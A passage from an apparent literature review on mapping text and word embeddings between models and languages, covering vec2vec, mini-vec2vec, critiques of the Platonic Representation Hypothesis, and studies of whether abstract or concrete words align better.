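
Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with a single matrix that stays close to a rotation. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract each space's average vector from all its vectors, then scale them to length one.
2. Group the passages of each space into 20 clusters and compute the centre of each cluster.
3. Compute the similarities $S_{ij}$ between the centres within each space, and look for the pairing $\pi$ of centres that makes the two tables of similarities most alike:

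$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

4. Describe every passage by its similarities to the centres. Because the centres now correspond, these descriptions are comparable across the two spaces. For each passage in the first space, find the 50 passages in the second with the most similar descriptions, and average their vectors to get a stand-in partner.
5. Solve the Procrustes problem with these stand-in pairs.
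6. Refine the result. Map a sample of 10,000 passages, take the average of each one's 50 nearest target vectors as its new partner, solve again, and average the new matrix with the old one. After many rounds, group the first space into 500 clusters, use their mapped centres as starting points for clustering the second space, and fit once more on the pairs of centres.

As a made-up example of the third step, suppose the first space has clusters about films, music and rivers. The similarity is 0.6 between films and music, 0.2 between films and rivers, and 0.1 between music and rivers. The second space has centres A, B and C, with similarities of 0.55 between A and C, 0.25 between B and C, and 0.15 between A and B. The best pairing matches the largest similarity with the largest and the smallest with the smallest, so C must be films, A music and B rivers. The method uses only the similarities,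 without knowledge of the topics. Since a single clustering often goes wrong, Dar repeated the second and third steps 30 times and joined the resulting descriptions.

With about 26,000 Natural Questions passages on each side, and again tested among 8,192 passages, mini-vec2vec scored between 96% and 100% in all 20 directions. From E5 to GTR it scored 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics card. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results, except for GTR and GTE. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution for this pair, with about 90% accuracy. Dar therefore used 30 clusters for it, which made this less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

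Dar's result also implies that encoders with different architectures arrange Wikipedia passages in broadly the same way, because a matrix close to a rotation can't correct large differences in shape. Even the coarse arrangement of 20 topics is similar enough to identify each topic without using the text.

### Why a passage is easier to find than a term

A mapping can find the right passage even when its vectors land far from their targets. In translation from GTR to E5, mini-vec2vec found the right passage 98% of the time, although the average cosine between a mapped vector and its target was 0.49, an angle of about 60°. Dar points out that subtracting the average vector lowers the cosine, because all the vectors of an encoder share a large common component. That component doesn't help distinguish passages, so the lower figure is more relevant.

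The mapping succeeds because the other passages are mostly about something else. Let $a$ be the cosine between a mapped vector and its true counterpart, and $s$ the cosine between the counterpart and a competitor. The competitor wins if

$$u > \frac{a}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{1+s}}$$

where $u$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how directly the mapping's error points towards the competitor. With $a = 0.49$, an unrelated passage ($s = 0$) wins only if $u$ exceeds 0.56. For a near-synonym with $s = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.13.

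Errors caused by a difference in use aren't random. If one encoder places "fairness" closer to "equality" than the other does, the error points towards "equality". If errors instead pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, $u$ would rarely reach even 0.13, and near-synonyms would be fairly safe.

A passage also contains many words, so one word has limited influence on its vector. Two encoders could represent "reasonable" very differently and still match a clause about payment deadlines, because "payment", "invoice" and "thirty days" identify it. A more relevant test for agreements would use a pool of clauses that differ only in the disputed term, such as "reasonable efforts", "best efforts" and "good-faith efforts". The high scores on Natural Questions are weak evidence about the results of such a test.

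### Tweets and medical records

Jha and colleagues also applied their mappings, still fitted on Natural Questions, to 800 tweets from the TweetTopic collection and 8,192 patient records from the hospital database MIMIC. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for selected directions.

| Direction | mini-vec2vec, Natural Questions | vec2vec, Natural Questions | vec2vec, tweets | vec2vec, medical records |
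|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99 | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Stella to GTR | 96 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| Granite to GTE | 98 | 95 | 95 | 8 |
| GTR to E5 | 98 | 84 | 53 | 1 |
| E5 to GTR | 96 | 82 | 80 | 1 |
| GTE to E5 (both BERT) | 100 | 99 | 91 | 54 |
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Over the 14 directions between different backbones, vec2vec averaged 92% on tweets and 21% on medical records. The tweet score is somewhat inflated because the pool was a tenth the size. Jha and colleagues write that vec2vec's performance extends to both kinds of text. This is a generous description of the medical record result, although 21% is far above the chance rate of one in 8,192.

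In translations from Granite to GTE, accuracy dropped from 95% on Natural Questions to 8% on patient records, even though the average cosine between a translated vector and its target only fell from 0.87 to 0.85. Accuracy dropped apparently because patient records lie close together in GTE's space. A baseline method with almost no information about which record was the right one still reached an average cosine of 0.92 with it.

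E5 and GTE vectors for the medical records already correspond almost perfectly. Without any mapping, E5 vectors matched 98% of the records to their GTE counterparts, but after translation by vec2vec they matched only 60%. Translation may also have weakened the correspondence between encoders with different backbones, where no such easy comparison is available. The neural networks in vec2vec were fitted on Wikipedia answers and can behave unpredictably on text unlike their training data. A rotation might carry over better, but Dar tested only on Natural Questions.

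Another experiment by Jha and colleagues comes closer to testing terms. They compared each translated record with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one of the ten nearest descriptions applied to the patient. Translation between different backbones succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% for a single encoder without translation. On tweets, where the labels were 19 broad topics such as sports, translated vectors did about as well as untranslated ones. Translation seems to preserve the general subject of a text much better than its specific content.

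Jha and colleagues stress a more encouraging case, in which the translated vectors preserved the concept of "alveolar periostitis" even though the term never appears in the texts they used to fit the mapping. One example can't outweigh the averages, but it shows that a mapping can sometimes translate a specialised term it was never fitted on.

### Differences in architecture, size and training data

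Two encoders can differ in their training data, and the texts used to fit the mapping between them can differ too. With word embeddings, these differences usually occur together, because the words being mapped come from the corpora that trained the models. Researchers can separate the two differences when they use text encoders, since any encoder can embed any text.

In the main experiments of Jha and colleagues and of Dar, the encoders differ in architecture and training data, but the texts used to fit the mapping are random samples of one collection. Both sets of embeddings therefore cover the same topics in the same proportions. The tests on tweets and medical records change only the texts to which the finished mapping is applied. Neither study fits a mapping between different kinds of text, such as contracts and news, where Søgaard and colleagues saw word mappings collapse. Clusters could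 easily fail to correspond if one side had no texts about films and the other had none about rivers.

The encoders' training data probably overlap as well, since most general-purpose encoders were presumably trained on a good deal of Wikipedia. These tests are therefore more informative about different products trained on similar public text than about two communities that each train an encoder on private documents.

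A difference in model size alone doesn't seem to prevent translation. Jha and colleagues translated between GTE and a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which has 37 times as many parameters as GTE and produces embeddings with 2,560 dimensions instead of 768. Accuracy was 92% from GTE to Qwen and 88% in the other direction, though the correct match had to be found among only 1,024 passages.

A difference in the kind of training matters more. CLIP learns from images together with their captions. Translation into its space succeeded for 0% to 35% of passages, and translation out of it for 0% to 72%, depending on the other encoder. CLIP also has fewer dimensions and accepts only short texts, so training on images may not be the only cause of the failures.

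### Whether models are converging

Vec2vec builds on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They hypothesized that as neural networks grow more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even between image and text models, because all of them approach a common statistical model of reality. If so, mapping problems should shrink as models improve. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which the common structure can be learned and used for translation without any paired data.

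In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that part of the apparent convergence is a statistical artefact. Some common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

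To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items of one model so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, and recompute the score many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a $\tau$ of 0.30 becomes 0.14. When the raw score is a maximum over layers, they also take the maximum over layers after shuffling.

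They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with their texts. One global score, linear CKA, compares the similarities among all items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. The score for shared nearest neighbours barely changed, with a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

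In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once, since the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the global scores are sensitive to them. They built a global score that also ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and counts how many links the two models' trees share. After calibration, this score also rose with the models' ability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score over the 204 pairs was 0.97.

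They then required the distances to agree as well. A link or neighbour that both models share counts in proportion to

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and $\tau$ is now a tolerance. A difference of 10% in length gives a weight of 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1, and almost zero when it is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept on average 86%, 39% and 6% of its value, and the global score 83%, 35% and 6%. Some decline is built into the formula. It is more telling that the advantage of more capable models also faded as the criterion became stricter.

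Differences in distance leave an error that no rotation can remove. Results from You and colleagues suggest that better models won't necessarily reduce that error, even if they increasingly agree on which items belong together. However, both reanalyses compare language models with models of images or video. Two text encoders have much more in common, and the near-rotation that Dar found is direct evidence that they agree globally.

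*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation of why items might have the same neighbours in different embedding models even when the distances differ. In its statistical model, each item has a small set of attributes, and its vector is a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. An item's attributes are the same in every embedding model, but the weights, directions and noise differ. When the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, two items lie close together only if they share enough attributes, so items tend to have the same neighbours in different embedding models.

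To test this, they extracted such attributes with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The extracted features usually matched more closely across models than the original vectors did, especially between image and text models. On this account, two encoders could both associate "fairness" with equal treatment and with getting what one deserves, but weight the two differently. They would then place the term in the same general region but differ in whether "equality" or "merit" is closer to it.

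### Matching from nearby anchors

If two encoders agree more on short distances than on long ones, a mapping between them should rely on nearby anchors. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, measured distances between the same pairs of documents in the embedding spaces of two commercial encoders, from Mistral and OpenAI. In a collection of arguments, the two encoders' distances had a correlation above 0.8 for close pairs and near zero for distant pairs. Part of this drop may be statistical, because most unrelated documents are nearly the same distance from each other, which leaves little variation to correlate. That would also explain how Dar could match cluster centres, which average over many documents.

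Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason why short distances should agree. Most text encoders learn by contrastive training, which pulls two versions of the same text together and pushes different texts apart. Around any one text, they approximate these two pressures by

$$c\,\mathrm{tr}(G) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\det G$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how much the encoder stretches small differences in each direction. The first term favours shrinking and the second favours spreading out, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The minimum is $G = \frac{\lambda}{2c}I$, which stretches all directions equally. Two encoders at their minimum therefore agree on short distances up to a constant factor, $\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_2}$.

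The proof assumes that the two versions of a text differ equally in all directions. That may be reasonable for random rewording, but it leaves out the case that matters most for disputed terms. If one encoder's training pairs use "fair" and "equal" interchangeably and the other's don't, the first encoder will shrink the direction separating the two words more, and short distances will differ between the encoders.

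Their method starts with as few as 15 known pairs, which serve as anchors. It describes each document by its distances to a small set of anchors, giving more weight to nearby ones, and matches documents with similar descriptions. It repeats this with many different sets and uses the matches that recur most often as new anchors. In the main tests, 30% of the documents were common to both sides, and the method had to find them. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found.

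| Collection | Encoders | Procrustes | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | Qwen, OpenAI | 19.3 | 88.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | GTE, OpenAI | 9.9 | 86.0 |
| ArguAna (arguments) | GTE, Mistral | 8.4 | 80.7 |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | Mistral, OpenAI | 2.9 | 82.2 |
| FiQA (finance) | Qwen, KaLM | 2.4 | 79.8 |

Most of the advantage of Chen and colleagues' method may come from collecting more anchors. Without its repeated rounds of adding anchors and refitting, it scored only 1.9% in a similar test on SciDocs. The Procrustes baseline had no such rounds, and its fifteen pairs are far too few to determine a rotation, so the gap doesn't show that a rotation fits these spaces badly.

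The scores on specialist collections are more informative, since they suggest that encoders agree well enough on medical and financial documents to match most of them, provided that the method can find anchors in the same field. When the 30 starting pairs came from a different collection, 77% to 87% of the proposed matches were still correct. The low accuracy of vec2vec on patient records may therefore be due more to fitting on the wrong kind of text than to the medical subject matter, although hospital records are probably more alike than the documents in NFCorpus. Like the vec2vec test, this one matches whole documents, so it doesn't measure agreement on the terms in them.

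### Rarer words in current models

Bangachev and colleagues embedded individual common English words with six language models of up to 4 billion parameters and six text encoders. They ranked the words by frequency, split them into consecutive groups of 500, and counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours within its group were the same in two models.

Agreement fell steadily as words became rarer. The decline was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. This fits the sampling-noise model for rare words. The pattern was clearest between language models and text encoders, and somewhat weaker between two models of the same type.

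The trend persisted among words that every model treats as a single piece, so it isn't just a result of models often splitting rare words into several pieces, which could make their vectors less comparable. It also persisted among nouns alone, so it doesn't merely reflect the many grammatical words at the top of a frequency list.

When comparing models of the same type, Bangachev and colleagues left out pairs from the same family, since such models share training data and much of their noise, as the two Czech models did. In a separate analysis of captioned images, two models agreed more when the less trained one had seen more text, which is consistent with the point that noise depends mostly on the smaller count.

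A word can lose neighbours and still be matched correctly, so we can't convert these results into P@1. But they make it less likely that the problem of rare words is limited to small, old models. Current models are trained on far more text for every word, yet their neighbours for rarer words still overlap less, even within a vocabulary of fairly common words.

None of these six studies separates abstract words from concrete ones. The nouns that Bangachev and colleagues tested presumably include both "justice" and "table", and an average over all the nouns would hide any difference between the two kinds.

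## Comparisons of abstract and concrete words

The sampling-noise model gives no reason to expect abstract words to map worse than concrete words that are otherwise alike, but the two kinds usually differ in other ways too. Some studies have found that concrete words correspond better across languages or models, others have found that abstract words do, and one large study found no difference.

Most of these researchers classify words by concreteness ratings. Volunteers score each word by how directly people can sense what it refers to, so "apple" scores high and "justice" scores low. Only two of the studies on words fit a mapping between spaces. The others compare distances or neighbours within each space, which a rotation can't change.

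### A thousand everyday meanings in 41 languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings, such as "dog", "sad" and "daughter". They took translations from a dictionary database and used fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. For each meaning and each pair of languages, they measured whether the word relates to its neighbours in the same way in both:

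1. Find the 100 words on the list that are closest to the word in the first language, and record how similar each one is to it.
2. Translate the word and its neighbours into the second language, and record the similarities there.
3. Compute the correlation between the two sets of similarities.
4. Start again from the second language and average the two correlations.

For example, the closest neighbours of the English "beautiful" include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French *beau* has similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to the translations of these words. The correlation across these three neighbours alone would be only 0.16. The French figures are all lower, but a uniform drop would not affect the correlation. It is low because "love" is the second closest of the three in English but clearly the closest in French.

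The scores correlate moderately with people's ratings of how similar the two words in each pair are in meaning. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs.

Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a word's concreteness and its score (p = 0.33). Words for numbers, times and family members scored highest, and "day", "week", "son" and "aunt" all scored between 0.49 and 0.84. Concrete words ranged widely, from "food" at 0.42 and "dog" at 0.37 to "feather" and "branch" at 0.12. "Sad" scored 0.32, higher than "water" at 0.28.

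They explain the high scores by the internal structure of these domains. If two languages both count in tens, "five" has nearly the same relation to "ten" as *cinco* has to *diez*. Terms for close family members differ along a few dimensions, such as sex and generation. A shared system like this determines how its words relate to each other, whether or not they refer to things people can see or touch.

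Structure also raises the score in a less interesting way. Suppose that both languages use a word identically, but that noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affects each similarity. If the true similarities to the 100 neighbours have a standard deviation of $s$, the expected correlation is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 0.05^2}$$

"Five" is much closer to other numbers than to anything else, so its similarities to other words vary a lot. With $s = 0.15$, its expected score is 0.90. A word whose neighbours all lie at about the same distance might have $s = 0.03$ and an expected score of 0.26, even though its meaning, like that of "five", is the same in both languages.

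A benchmark from Thompson and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. Two English models trained on different corpora had an average score of only 0.53. "Thirty" scored 0.98 and "rustle" scored 0, although English speakers presumably don't disagree about what "rustle" means. A score of 0.37 for "dog" across languages therefore indicates more similarity in meaning than it appears to.

The benchmark is more relevant than the results across languages for two parties who each have their own model of English. It shows that even everyday words can have quite different relations to their neighbours in two models of the same language. The article doesn't break the benchmark down by concreteness, though.

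Noise doesn't explain all the differences between languages. Scores were higher for languages whose speakers have similar cultures, even after controlling for geography and language history. The link with culture was strongest for words about food, time, animals and the body, and weakest for words about motion, basic actions, emotion and thinking. So culture can affect the use of quite concrete words.

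### Ten thousand words grouped by concreteness

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that distances between concrete words are more similar across languages than distances between abstract words. They sampled 1,000 words from each tenth of the concreteness scale, translated them with Google Translate, and trained word2vec on Wikipedia in 35 languages. Within each of the ten groups, they computed the distance between every pair of words in each language and correlated these distances across languages. The correlation between a group's concreteness and its similarity across languages was 0.82.

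Machine translation could produce such a result by itself, because a word like "commitment" has several possible translations and the program may choose a poor one. To avoid this problem, Lewis and colleagues also used 38,500 short English essays by people with 35 native languages. They trained a separate model on the essays from each native language, about 1,100 per model, and compared the same English words across models. The correlation with concreteness was 0.78.

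The essays are a fairly good stand-in for communities that share a language but use it differently. All the writers answered the same 28 prompts, so differences in topic are small. However, many of the writers were still learning English, which may not be true of two organisations negotiating a contract.

The figures of 0.82 and 0.78 say little about the size of the effect, because they are correlations across ten groups, not across thousands of words. Averaging removes most of the variation among individual words. If concreteness and alignment had a correlation of only $r = 0.05$ among individual words, the expected correlation among averages of 1,000 words would be

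$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r^2)/1000}} \approx 0.85$$

Lewis and colleagues didn't average scores for individual words, so this calculation is only a guide. But it shows that a very weak effect can produce a correlation as high as theirs. They also acknowledge that concreteness explains only part of the variation between languages.

One of the supplement's two checks on the essay results concerns word frequency. Concrete words were rarer in the essays, so noise from small samples should have reduced their agreement. The finding that they agreed more is therefore more convincing.

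For the other check, Lewis and colleagues built 35 corpora that each mixed essays from all the native languages. If agreement was lower for abstract words merely because they occur in more varied contexts, it should also be lower across these mixed corpora. It wasn't (r = 0.02, p = 0.96). However, agreement was around 0.99 for every group, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Agreement that high is also surprising for models trained on about 1,100 short essays, given how much Antoniak and Mimno's models varied when the selection of documents changed.

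The method compares abstract words only with other abstract words, which is another weakness that neither check addresses. If concrete words fall into clear groups such as foods, animals and tools, their distances vary widely, and the correlation will be high for the same reason as with "five". If abstract words lie closer together, their distances vary less and noise lowers the correlation more.

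There is some evidence that abstract words lie closer together than concrete words. In *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, Botch and Finn (2024) took nouns from four spoken stories and clustered their GloVe vectors by meaning. The clusters of abstract nouns were more similar to one another than the clusters of concrete nouns were.

### Why the two results differ

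Lewis and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to which words were studied. Thompson and colleagues chose their words by domain, and most fall towards the concrete end of the scale. This narrow range makes any effect of concreteness harder to detect. The abstract words on the list may also be unusual, because they include numbers and units of time, which form regular systems, unlike words such as "injustice" and "democracy".

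The other part of their explanation is that Thompson and colleagues compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours, whereas Lewis and colleagues included distant words too. When Lewis and colleagues clustered words by meaning, distances within a cluster correlated more strongly across languages than distances between clusters, by 0.038 for Wikipedia and 0.058 for the essays. The word "sacred" may be near "deity" in two languages, while the distance between religion and astronomy differs. If abstract words differ mainly in such distant relations, a measure based on near neighbours would miss much of the difference.

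Applying each method to the other team's words can test these explanations. Lewis and colleagues repeated the analysis of Thompson and colleagues and reported "a small negative relationship between concreteness and semantic alignment". Taken literally, this means that abstract words aligned slightly better, which contradicts their main finding. But they also report that the relationship is stronger with their own larger set of words, so they may have meant that more concrete words vary less.

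An unsigned, undated online notebook, *concreteness analyses*, appears to come from the same project. For 594 of Thompson and colleagues' words, it reports a correlation of 0.05 between concreteness and their alignment score (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.13), which is not distinguishable from zero. It also reports no correlation between concreteness and the Lewis team's alignment measure on these words.

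So the choice of measure probably isn't the main reason for the conflict. Thompson and colleagues may have chosen suitable words but too few of them. With 594 words, a correlation must reach about 0.08 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.05 would usually go undetected. That same correlation could still produce a clear trend across ten large groups. The two findings are therefore compatible if concrete words align only slightly better than abstract ones.

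The choice of measure still greatly affects which words appear badly aligned. *Concreteness analyses* reports a correlation of only 0.31 between the two alignment measures on the same words, so they share about a tenth of their variance. Thompson and colleagues' measure gave much higher scores to words for quantities and family members.

### Mappings for abstract and physical nouns

In *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, Peng and Søgaard (2024) took nouns for 4,397 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, in English and six other languages. They obtained each noun's vector by asking a multilingual language model to summarise the concept in one word. They then fitted a Procrustes rotation from each of the other languages into English, using 1,500 abstract and 1,500 physical concepts, and tested it on equal numbers of both kinds. The table gives P@1 in per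 cent.

| Model | French, abstract | French, physical | Average of six languages, abstract | Average of six languages, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 63.5 | 50.1 | 29.4 | 23.6 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 64.9 | 52.5 | 24.7 | 18.3 |
| mT0-xxl | 59.9 | 46.8 | 38.2 | 32.7 |
| Aya101 | 58.5 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 31.1 |

Abstract nouns scored higher for every model in every language. They also had more senses, 2.94 on average compared with 1.96 for physical nouns. Peng and Søgaard had first considered whether physical nouns have more senses, since people often use them as metaphors.

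They concluded that frequency was the likely cause. The median abstract noun occurs 12,787 times in the English Wikipedia, and the median physical noun 5,122 times. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare abstract and physical nouns of equal frequency. For words that already occur thousands of times, the sampling-noise model predicts little benefit from doubling the frequency, except where competitors are very close. But the Basque or Thai counterpart of a physical noun such as "lizard" may be much rarer than the English word. Frequency also affected the between-model agreement that Bangachev and colleagues measured, even among common words.

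The result may not apply to the vaguest abstract nouns, because Peng and Søgaard left out WordNet's most general concepts. It also concerns languages within a single model that learned them all together, an advantage that two organisations with separate models don't have. Peng and Søgaard themselves note that Kementchedjhieva and colleagues found physical concepts easier than abstract ones in earlier work on bilingual dictionaries.

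In *Aligning Embedding Spaces Across Languages to Identify Word Level Equivalents*, Kaminaga, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found concrete words easier to translate than abstract ones, this time from English to Mandarin. They described each English word by its similarities to 200 anchor words, and each Mandarin word by its similarities to the anchors' translations. A small neural network then learned to pick translations from almost 100,000 Mandarin words.

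| English test words | Number of words | Correctly translated |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, emotional | 195 | 14.4% |
| Concrete, not emotional | 684 | 8.5% |
| Abstract, emotional | 299 | 5.7% |
| Abstract, not emotional | 536 | 4.7% |

Across both emotional categories, this comes to about 10% for concrete words and 5% for abstract ones. The difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence because the translation model performed so poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.4% on the test words. Kaminaga and colleagues don't report how frequent the two kinds of word were, so frequency may have affected the comparison.

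They regard words with several meanings as the main limitation. "Grave", for example, is one of their concrete emotional words, but it can also mean "serious". Among abstract words, emotional ones had an advantage of only one percentage point, which is well within chance for samples of this size. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about value-laden terms, though many of them carry emotion.

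### Neighbours in models trained on the same text

In the comparisons across languages, a low score for abstract words could result from a difference in use, a poor translation or noise. In *Evaluating Textual and Visual Semantic Neighborhoods of Abstract and Concrete Concepts*, Naber, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025) ruled out several of these causes by training four kinds of English word vectors (word2vec, fastText, GloVe and plain co-occurrence counts) on one web corpus.

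They selected 500 very abstract nouns, such as "idea" and "justice", 500 from the middle of the scale, such as "story" and "election", and 500 very concrete ones, such as "apple" and "car". In each model, they found each noun's 25 nearest neighbours among 5,448 nouns, then counted how many neighbours two models shared. They corrected this overlap for chance with a formula like that of Gröger and colleagues.

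The score was 0.50 to 0.69 for abstract nouns, 0.58 to 0.77 for concrete nouns and 0.54 to 0.73 for nouns in between, depending on the pair of models. Concrete nouns scored about 0.08 higher than abstract nouns, or two of the 25 neighbours.

The test also included three newer text encoders, whose outputs were averaged over 35 sentences for each noun. Across all pairs of text models, concrete nouns scored up to 0.18 higher than abstract ones. Between text and image models, the best score was 0.26 for concrete nouns and 0.14 for abstract ones. This second gap is unsurprising, since a search for pictures of an "idea" doesn't return consistent results.

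The four word-vector models were trained on the same text, so differences between communities cannot explain why the models differ. The neighbours of an abstract noun evidently depend somewhat more on the training method than those of a concrete noun do. If two organisations used different methods, their models could differ more on "justice" than on "apple" even if both organisations used the words identically.

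Naber and colleagues describe no control for word frequency, so a difference in frequency could widen or narrow the gap. The shape of the neighbourhoods could also affect it. "Apple" has a fairly definite set of neighbours, such as other fruits, while "idea" is loosely related to many words at nearly the same distance, which makes its list of neighbours less stable. Like the instability that Wendlandt and colleagues found, this need not lower P@1.

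### Whether people disagree more about abstract words

Models learn from what people write, so they may differ more on abstract words if people do. *CONcreTEXT norms*, a study of concreteness ratings in Italian and English, cites evidence that people agree less when they list properties and associations for abstract words than for concrete ones. This could be because abstract words tend to have more meanings. If one person thinks of "interest" as curiosity and another as a charge on a loan, they will list different associations even if they agree about both senses.

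Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, tested 20 adults on 90 words. Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90* describes the words as Chinese nouns that range from physical objects to logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect", and include social and emotional concepts. The participants rated how the words relate to one another, and the researchers measured the brain activity each word evoked. By both measures, participants differed more from one another on more abstract words.

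Botch and Finn used recordings of brain activity from 45 people as they listened to four stories. They compared the pattern that concrete nouns evoked as a group with the pattern for abstract nouns. The abstract pattern varied more between people, which agrees with Wang and Bi, but it also varied more within the same person from one story to the next. The concrete pattern was stable enough to identify the right person out of 45 in 14% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the abstract pattern and 2.2% by chance.

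Botch and Finn therefore reject the view that each person understands abstract words in their own stable way. If that were true, the pattern should have been consistent within each person. They think abstract words are less stable in general. Their experiment can't fully settle this, because the stories contained different words. A person may respond differently to "idea" in one story and "plan" in another simply because they are different words.

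By contrast, a larger study found in all three of its experiments that brain activity was more consistent across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, measured brain activity while people rated how familiar they found each of 806 nouns. The experiments had 44, 44 and 23 participants. In one network of brain regions, the correlation between concreteness and consistency was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38, respectively. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for word frequency, word length, the age at which people learn the word and the variety of its contexts.

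The controls and the larger number of words make this result hard to dismiss. But people can show similar brain activity without understanding a word the same way. Mazurchuk and colleagues found that abstract words were associated with regions involved in social and emotional processing. Two people could both respond to "fairness" in those regions and still apply the word to different cases. Wang and Bi's ratings are closer to what an embedding space represents, because the participants judged how words relate to each other. They are some evidence that people disagree more about abstract words, though they cover only 90 words.

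A comparison of people and language models suggests that their agreement on how abstract words are can hide other differences. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) showed 40 German speakers three nouns at a time and asked them to pick the one that fitted least well. They used the answers to estimate the similarities among 40 nouns, then compared these with the similarities in five German models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec. Much of this agreement depended on concreteness. It weakened when the researchers removed the part of the vectors that predicts concreteness, but not when they removed frequency, word length or similarity of spelling.

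People and models may agree that "figure" is more abstract than "face" without agreeing on much else. Iaia and colleagues probably strengthened this effect by choosing nouns with related meanings but different degrees of concreteness.

### Frequency, senses, part of speech and structure

Abstract and concrete words differ in several ways that affect how well their embeddings correspond between spaces. These differences don't all favour the same kind of word, which can help explain why the results conflict.

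| Difference | Which kind it favours | Result it may help explain | Result it can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract words are often more frequent in general text | Abstract | Higher P@1 for abstract nouns in Peng and Søgaard | Better agreement on concrete words in the essays of Lewis and colleagues |
| Abstract words often have more senses | Concrete | Better agreement on concrete words in Lewis and colleagues and in Naber and colleagues | Higher P@1 for abstract nouns in Peng and Søgaard |
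| Verbs are more common among abstract words and align poorly | Concrete | Better agreement on concrete words in Lewis and colleagues | Better agreement on concrete nouns in Naber and colleagues |
| Some domains have a regular internal structure | Depends on the words chosen | High scores for numbers and times in Thompson and colleagues | Higher P@1 for abstract nouns in Peng and Søgaard, unless those nouns happen to be more structured |

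Concrete words were rarer than abstract ones in the learners' essays and in the four stories that Botch and Finn used, and physical nouns were rarer in WordNet. A comparison on general vocabulary that doesn't control for frequency is therefore likely to make abstract words look easier to map than they are. This strengthens the results of Lewis and colleagues on the essays and weakens those of Peng and Søgaard.

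Specialised abstract terms lack the advantage of being very common, as "time" and "idea" are. "Estoppel", a legal rule that stops people from going back on certain statements, is one example. Two models trained on different text are likely to place it less accurately, as with other rare words. Thompson and colleagues studied a thousand everyday meanings, and Peng and Søgaard studied common nouns, so we can't learn much about such a term from either study.

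The number of senses is harder to separate from abstractness. Thompson and colleagues found lower alignment for words with more meanings, such as the Hungarian *hét*, which means both "seven" and "week". One could control for the number of senses to test whether abstractness matters by itself. But for someone comparing two models, the extra senses are part of the problem, because two corpora may use them in different proportions. Choosing texts that use each word in only one sense would reduce this problem.

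Part of speech accounted for 16% of the variation in Thompson and colleagues' scores. Numerals and question words aligned best, while verbs, conjunctions and prepositions aligned worst. In the learners' essays, by contrast, Lewis and colleagues found that grammatical words such as "and" and "the" agreed better than other words. The results aren't directly comparable, because all the essays are in English and follow the same grammar, whereas prepositions work differently from one language to another. Part of speech can't explain the whole advantage of concrete words, since Naber and colleagues found that advantage even when comparing nouns only with other nouns.

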